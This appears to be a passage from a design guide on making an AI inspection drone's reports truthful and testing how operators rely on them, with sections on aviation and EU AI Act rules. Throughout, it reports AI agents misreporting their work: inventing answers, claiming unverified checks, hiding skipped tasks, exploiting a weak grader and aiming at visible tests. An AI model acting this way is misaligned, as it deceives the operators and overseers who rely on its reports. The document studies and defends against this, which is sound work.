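One way to get more truthful reports is to train the model to write them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that separates the report from the work:

1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. A further instruction asks it for a "confession", a second text about that answer.
3. The confession lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and names anything uncertain.
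4. During training, a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a fault.

The separation matters because ordinary training combines aims such as being correct, helpful and agreeable in one reward, so an answer that only looks right can score well. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself, collect a reward for doing so, and still keep the reward for the original answer.

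In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met this requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, so it is a poor guide to the proportion of violations that stayed hidden. If an agent breaks an instruction in 20 of 100 tasks and admits to 16, the rate by this definition is only 4 per cent, but the agent has concealed a fifth of its violations.

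Another experiment tested whether the model would learn to fool a weak grader, which OpenAI used for both answers and confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. Apparently, telling the truth was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. This is encouraging, although OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model on relatively little data.

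One objection to relying on confessions that find no fault, raised in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, is that "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the original work. If the agent confesses that it skipped four of the 40 welds, the operator can check those four, but if it reports that it examined all 40, she has no shorter list to check.

A clean confession still carries some information, even though the objection is right about any single report. In the example above, the agent would report no fault in 84 of the 100 confessions (assuming it never admits to something it didn't do), and 4 of these would be wrong. A clean confession therefore lowers the chance of a hidden violation from 20 to about 5 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on how serious a missed weld would be.

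A model also can't confess to something it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. If the agent works from an outdated list that omits a weld, it can confess honestly and never mention that weld.

A designer who can't train the model can at least ask it specific questions at the end of each task. In one experiment Anthropic described, a model disclosed an unrequested change only when someone asked about it directly. A question like "Which files did you not open?" is harder to answer with a general claim of success than "Is everything done?"

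Written rules can support truthful reporting. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI presents confessions as part of its effort to make models follow such policies and report truthfully on what they do. Such a rule is a target for training, so the designer shouldn't treat it as evidence of how the model behaves. In more than a quarter of the misreports that Tang and colleagues found, the agent claimed to have met a condition set by the developer, despite visible evidence that it hadn't. Adding "always report honestly" to the agent's instructions is worth doing, but the agent may break that instruction too.

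### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Mirsky and colleagues caution that this reasoning can leave out factors that influenced the answer, so it may not fully show an operator why the agent skipped a weld or called a line a crack.

The reasoning is still useful when it contradicts the report. In OpenAI's letter example, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact word counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate them. Anyone who read this would have doubted the word counts it confidently stated in its answer.

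But reasoning that agrees with the report is weak support for it. In the session with sixteen blank answers, the invented choices appeared in both the agent's reasoning and its summary, and only the record of what the tool had returned showed that they were false.

It is also hard to establish why an agent misreports. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in nearly half of the episodes involving misreports. *Why do models task game* examines behaviour such as falsely claiming that a task is complete. It considers a real tendency to cheat as well as innocent causes, such as following a crude rule of thumb or making a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. The cause matters to a developer who wants to retrain the model, but the operator needs to know about the four missing welds whatever the cause.

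Interpretability research examines a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while producing text, to avoid relying on the model's own account. If researchers could reliably identify a pattern that accompanies statements the model treats as false, software could mark those sentences in a report. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured give some reason to think that the representations contain useful information. But these probabilities are much simpler to obtain than a reading of internal representations, and they still missed many errors.

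Even a perfect reading of the model's internals could show that the model treated "weld 17 inspected" as true, but not that a photograph of weld 17 exists, so a model that had confused two file names would pass the check. The method also needs access to those internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Building the report from records

A more direct approach is to take as much of the report as possible from records that the model doesn't write. For the crack-finding agent, the designer could arrange it like this:

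1. **Fix the list.** Before the agent starts, the operator approves a numbered list of the 40 welds.
2. **Record the actions.** The program that runs the agent logs each file it opens, each error and each result. The agent can't edit this log.
3. **Count.** Ordinary software compares the log with the list and works out how many welds the agent examined, and which ones it didn't.
4. **Let the model explain.** The model adds what the counts can't express, such as a likely reason for a blurred photograph. Each statement must link to an entry in the log.
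5. **Check the links.** The software confirms that each entry exists and contains what the statement claims. It labels anything else "not verified".

This would have prevented the invented decisions, because software copying the sixteen answers from the log into the file would have copied sixteen blanks. Step 1 also follows advice from Mirsky and colleagues that the software coordinating an agent should track the agent's outstanding commitments while it works.

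Transluce's rules for judging a session are a good guide to the last step. Under these rules, a claim is false reporting if the record contradicts it, or if the agent says it verified something that it never tested or couldn't observe. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Transluce considered this borderline because the agent had written the link and deployed it successfully. The agent could have listed the link under "Deployed, not viewed" instead.

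Transluce's example of accurate reporting is an agent that said 256 tests had passed and 8 had not been selected, which matched the output exactly. An agent that gives a warning also has to name the specific gap in its work. A user who reads "Let me know if you hit any problems" won't learn that nobody ran the tests.

A genuine link can still prove little, because the log may show that the agent opened the photograph of weld 12 but not whether it recognised the crack. Software can check the number of files, but somebody has to judge the quality of the work.

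Test results have the same limitation, because an agent can truthfully report that all tests pass when its work is not ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, passed the automated tests on 38 per cent of a set of programming tasks. When reviewers checked a sample of its submissions by hand, none was ready to use as it stood.

An agent may even aim at the tests instead of the goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving coding agents one set of tests and hiding another. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden ones combine features as a real user would. An agent that does well only on the visible tests has missed what the user wanted. The drone's designer can do the same by adding a few photographs with known cracks, which the agent can't tell apart from the others, and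 including the agent's results on them in the report.

### Rewriting "All 40 welds inspected"

The operator can't check this sentence, because "inspected" could mean that the drone photographed the weld, that the agent opened the file, or that a clear picture showed no crack. The sentence also doesn't identify the list the 40 came from. The version below splits the claim into statements that each have a source.

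| Line in the report | Source |
|---|---|
| Weld list version 3: 40 welds | The list the operator approved |
| 33 examined in sharp photographs: possible cracks at welds 12 and 27, none detected at the other 31 | The agent's recorded result for each weld, linked to the photograph, with sharpness measured by software |
| 3 examined in blurred photographs: welds 5, 22 and 23 | The same records |
| 2 not examined: welds 9 and 31, files would not open | Error messages in the log |
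| 2 not photographed: welds 17 and 18. Agent's explanation: scaffolding (not verified) | No files from the drone for these welds |
| 12 photographs renamed, nothing deleted or sent | Comparison of the folder before and after, and the email log |

Each weld appears in exactly one group, so the software can check that 33, 3, 2 and 2 add up to 40 and hold back the report if they don't. The operator can see at once that seven welds need another look. She also knows the scaffolding is only the agent's explanation, which she can check by looking at the bridge.

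The 31 welds with no detected crack remain the weakest part, because the result depends on how well the agent detects cracks. The report should put the agent's tested accuracy beside them, and the operator should open some of the photographs herself. If the agent had wrongly cleared 5 of the 31, opening three at random would give her a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, provided she recognised any crack she saw. Opening ten would raise that to 88 per cent. The software should choose the ten at random, since an operator in a hurry will tend to open the first ones on the list.

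## Testing whether the reports work and meet the rules

An operator can check a single report by opening ten random photographs, but before the drone goes into service, its designer has to find out whether its messages work together for the people who will use them. The FAA's 2003 design standard requires tests of automation in normal and failure modes, with the rest of the system, and in a realistic setting with representative users.

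The designer can divide this work into five tests. (The drone's figures in this section are invented.)

| Question | Test | Pass mark for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators understand each message? | Show it with a situation and ask what they would do | 19 of 20 operators choose a safe action |
| Do they know the situation? | Freeze the simulator, blank the screen and ask questions | 80% of answers right during a busy inspection |
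| Do they rely on the drone appropriately? | Mix wrong findings with right ones | Limits on both kinds of error, set from their costs |
| Do they cope with rare failures? | Surprise each operator with one failure | No lost drones, with enough operators to mean something |
| Are the messages true? | Compare them with the log and with independent measurements | No false or missing warnings |

Testing in this order helps diagnose failures. If an operator stays beside the girder in a rising wind, her results on the earlier tests help show whether she misread the warning or never noticed it.

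### Whether operators understand each message

An operator can answer "What does this message mean?" by repeating its words. A better question for "HOLD: LANDS HERE if link fails" is "The radio link has just failed. Where will you look for the drone?" Anyone who looks at the sky above the van has misunderstood the message.

The wrong answers are worth reading as well as counting. If five operators give the same wrong answer, the message probably suggests it, perhaps because the same word means something else on another model of drone. If their wrong answers all differ, the message is more likely to be unclear.

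The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a circular on how manufacturers can get cockpit alerts approved, recommends evaluating alerts individually and together, with pilots of varied backgrounds and expertise. So the drone's designer should also show the operator the wind warning and the propeller alarm together, and ask which one they would deal with first.

### Freezing the display

The usual test of situation awareness stops the simulator at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screen and asks about each stage of awareness. For the drone, the questions might be:

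- **Perception:** What is the motor power now?
- **Understanding:** Could the drone hold its position in a stronger gust?
- **Anticipation:** What will it do when it finishes this row?

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists this method among the main ones in aviation, along with questions during the task and self-ratings afterwards. Both alternatives have weaknesses. Asking "What is the wind speed?" during the task may prompt the operator to check a reading she had been neglecting. And if she doesn't know that the wind sensor has jammed, she can't take that into account when she rates her own awareness.

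Freezing the display isn't practical during a real flight, because the drone can't be paused. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore studied two brain measurements that don't interrupt the work. One records electrical activity and the other uses light to track blood oxygen. Until such methods are well established, the designer will have to do most of this testing in a simulator.

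She should keep the operators busy during the test. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that the awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. A score from a quiet flight would probably be too high.

A good awareness score is also only partial evidence that operators will act well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Researchers often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, which would mean that differences in awareness account for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance. The association also doesn't show that improving awareness through a display will improve performance, since skilled operators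 may do better on both.

Operators can also reach the right answer too late to use it, as most of the pilots did with the deleted altitude limits on the A320. The designer therefore has to measure what operators do as well as what they know.

### Accepting right findings and rejecting wrong ones

To measure appropriate reliance, the designer needs findings whose truth she already knows. Suppose an operator judges 100 of the drone's findings, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, with each of two displays:

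| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right findings accepted | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong findings rejected | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 87 |

If she had accepted everything without looking, she would have made 80 correct decisions, so display A adds only four.

Display B also helps her tell wrong findings from right ones, rather than just making her more suspicious. She rejects 23 findings with B and 12 with A. The 11 extra rejections are seven more wrong findings and four more right ones. Rejecting 11 at random from the 88 she accepted with A would have caught only one or two more wrong findings.

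Display A could still score higher on a questionnaire about trust. When the operator uses it, she disagrees with the drone less often and notices only eight mistakes instead of 15, unaware that she has accepted 12 wrong findings. The drone therefore seems more reliable to her, although its findings are equally accurate with both displays. The FAA's standard warns that higher trust isn't always better, because people may overlook the automation's errors. Trust ratings can help explain why operators ignore a display, but they can't show which display leads to better decisions.

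The total number of correct decisions can mislead too, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Take the earlier prices of £500 for a rope inspection and £5,000 for a missed crack. If every finding reports a crack, the operator books an inspection when she accepts one. If every finding reports that there is no crack, she books an inspection when she rejects one. The total costs are:

| What the 100 findings report | Display A | Display B | Inspect all 100 |
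|---|---|---|---|
| A crack | £64,000 | £78,500 | £50,000 |
| No crack | £66,000 | £36,500 | £50,000 |

For reports of cracks, display A is cheaper than B, but sending an engineer to every one would be cheaper still. For reports of no crack, display B is by far the best choice. The designer could therefore use B for the "no crack" reports and remove the operator's option to dismiss a reported crack without an inspection.

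Whether A or B leads to more correct decisions also depends on the share of findings that are wrong. If only 20 in 1,000 were wrong and the operator's acceptance and rejection rates stayed the same, she would make 939 correct decisions with A and 897 with B. B leads to more correct decisions only when more than 12.5 per cent of the findings are wrong. Her rates might also change, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. A test with many planted errors can therefore make operators seem more careful than they will be in service.

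The designer also needs to test many operators, not just one. Even if her decisions were independent of each other, the three-point difference between 84 and 87 would have a margin of error of about ten points either way at 95 per cent confidence. Each operator should use both displays, with a different set of findings on each, and half should start with B so that practice doesn't favour either display.

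### How little a short trial proves

Suppose operators face 60 simulated propeller failures and respond correctly every time. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *m*)<sup>60</sup>. The highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A designer who sees no misses in 60 trials still can't rule out a miss rate of about 5 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the designer would need 299 trials without a miss, and to show that it is below 0.1 per cent, 2,995.

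The same arithmetic applies to the pass mark in the drone's original specification, which required at least 18 of 20 operators to move clear of the girder. If exactly 18 do so, the true success rate could still be as low as 72 per cent. Even if all 20 do, it could be as low as 86 per cent.

These calculations assume independent trials. Showing six operators ten failures each doesn't produce 60 independent trials, partly because an operator who has just seen one failure will be watching for the next. Only the first failure is a real surprise, so the designer would need 60 people to test 60 surprises. Few companies can afford to test thousands of people, which is a reason to give the drone a safe automatic response instead of relying on a low miss rate that nobody has demonstrated.

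The simulated failures should include failures of the warnings themselves. In its circular on alerts, the FAA asks manufacturers to assess three such cases: the loss of all alerts, a malfunction, and the loss of one alert when the crew needs it. For the drone, the third case would be a strong wind while the wind sensor is jammed.

### Checking messages against the log

The simulator sessions also produce recordings that the designer can use to check whether the messages were true. She has to look for the event that each message reports, and also check that every event that should have caused a message did.

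Suppose the drone sent 400 messages over ten simulated flights, and the recordings contradict six of them. The flights also included 50 events that should have set off a warning, but only 47 did. A tester who checked only the 400 messages would find the six false ones but miss the three warnings that were never sent. The tester can also use the time stamps to find late messages, such as a power warning that appears after four seconds when the specification allows one second.

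The designer needs more than the drone's own log to check its messages. If the wind sensor jams at 4 metres per second, both the message and the log give 4. In the simulator, she can compare the message with the wind the simulator generated. Outdoors, she needs a separate instrument near the drone.

### US airworthiness rules

A bridge drone isn't an airliner, but two US rules for airliners show how far a law can go in specifying messages.

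The broader one is section 25.1302 of the US aviation regulations, which dates from May 2013. The eCFR's online version of the rule, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, current in August 2026, requires a manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely do all the tasks for which its cockpit equipment is intended. The crew must get the information they need for those tasks in a "clear and unambiguous manner". The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their errors. The rule sets these goals but doesn't prescribe any particular message.

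Section 25.1322, on alerts, is more exact. The current version took effect on 3 January 2011 and appears in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022). Every alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and to determine what to do about it, if anything. The rule sorts alerts by urgency:

| Alert | When the crew must know | When they must respond | Colour | Attention-getting cues |
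|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Through at least two senses |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | Through at least two senses |
| Advisory | No set time | Possibly later | Any except red or green | No such requirement |

Under these categories, the drone's alarm for a possible loose propeller has a poorly chosen colour. It puts a silent amber mark on the screen, which the operator can look at after the current photograph. The alarm is therefore an advisory, but amber is the colour for cautions. The FAA's circular recommends a separate colour for advisories, so a designer who follows it could make the mark blue.

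The rule also requires an alert to disappear when its condition ends. It doesn't explicitly require the alert to stay while the condition lasts, and the stall warning on Air France 447 stopped while the plane was still stalled. A specification should include both requirements.

Even exactly worded rules can be interpreted differently. The US and European versions of section 25.1322 are harmonised, but the European aviation regulator, EASA, has noted significant differences in how authorities interpret them. Human factors advisers to the FAA (2024) also saw an urgent need for empirical research on how alerts can best direct a crew's attention, so an alert can comply with the rule and still work badly.

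### What counts as evidence

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) describes five ways to show compliance with section 25.1302:

1. **Similarity.** The manufacturer compares the design with one that already has approval. But two features that work on separate aircraft may be incompatible in one cockpit.
2. **Design description.** Drawings and written explanations may be enough for a simple change.
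3. **Analysis.** A calculation might show, for example, that pilots can see every instrument from their seats.
4. **Evaluation.** People try the design in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, which need not match the final product.
5. **Test.** People try equipment that does match the final design, with an official of the regulator present.

The FAA expects stronger evidence for designs that are newer, more complex or more closely connected to other systems. Flight tests are the most realistic option but give testers the least control over conditions. The drone's designer can't set the crosswind to exactly 11 metres per second in a real flight, so she should collect most of her data in the simulator and use real flights to confirm the results.

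### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has similar goals for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Whether a bridge drone counts as high-risk depends on its exact use and on aviation law, so its manufacturer would need legal advice.

Article 13 concerns what a system's provider tells the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As quoted in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, it requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy, capabilities and limitations. Article 13 therefore prescribes some of the manual's content, but not the messages an operator sees during a flight.

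Article 14 concerns human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
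- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

The article doesn't set a pass mark for any of these. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise treats effective oversight as a set of sub-requirements, and notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest test of the five because it covers only awareness. An operator can explain automation bias correctly and still accept 12 of 20 wrong findings, so counting the wrong findings she accepts is a better test of whether the oversight works.

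Article 14 is much more specific about certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. It says the start date for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the same two new dates for the duty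 to inform deployers.

### IEEE 7001 and the level of detail

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard that sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. It has levels for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Alan Winfield and colleagues, who helped to write the standard, described the draft levels for users in 2021. Level 1 is a manual with examples of how the system behaves, and level 2 presents this material interactively. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user's needs.

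The drone would reach level 3 if its operator could press a button and read "Turned south: gusts at north pier above limit." The standard identifies the kind of explanation but leaves its wording to the designer. A higher level isn't necessarily better for the operator, since extra detail sometimes made decisions worse in the transparency experiments.

The rules differ in how much they settle:

| Rule | What it fixes | What the designer still has to decide |
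|---|---|---|
| Section 25.1302 | Goals for information, behaviour and error management | All the messages |
| Section 25.1322 | Urgency levels, colours, senses, and two kinds of content (the problem and the action) | Triggers and wording |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Topics for the instructions | Messages during use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | What overseers must be able to do | Messages, tests and pass marks |
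| IEEE 7001-2021 | The kind of explanation at each level | Which level to aim for, and the wording |

UN Regulation 157 goes further than any of these on timing, but it covers only one kind of automated driving. For most systems, a mediocre set of messages could satisfy the applicable rule, so the designer still needs her own tests.

### Signs of failure in use

Because tests before launch can't rule out rare problems, the designer should keep collecting evidence afterwards.

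**Ignored alerts.** She can count how often operators act after each type of alert. The FAA's circular warns that crews who get frequent false alerts may ignore a real one. If most alerts of one type are false, she should change what triggers them before she changes the operators' training.

**Workarounds.** The same circular doesn't accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main way to silence a false alert. The FAA adds in its guidance on section 25.1302 that crews may get around protections that become a nuisance in daily work. An operator who tapes over the drone's loudspeaker can't work with one of its alerts. If she keeps a handwritten list of finished girders, the screen is probably missing something she needs. Neither habit will appear in the drone's log, so the designer has to visit the van to see them.

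**Surprised operators.** The FAA's 2003 standard warns that automation with poor feedback, which it describes as silent, may surprise users. The designer should ask operators to report every time they wondered what the drone was doing, even if nothing went wrong. She can then replay the recording to see what was on the screen at the time. She should also look for sudden take-overs without a warning beforehand, because operators may not report a surprise that ended well.

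**Approvals within seconds.** A 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. An operator who approves it in two seconds can't have read it all. That may be reasonable for a familiar request to rename a file, but not for one to delete photographs. The designer should therefore compare approval times for actions the operator can undo with those for actions she can't.

If the times are equally short, the designer can plant a request that nobody should approve, such as "Delete all original photographs of span 2?" when no copies exist. The program that runs the agent should block the deletion even if the operator approves it, and operators should know in advance that such tests will happen. If most operators approve the request, the approval step isn't protecting the photographs.
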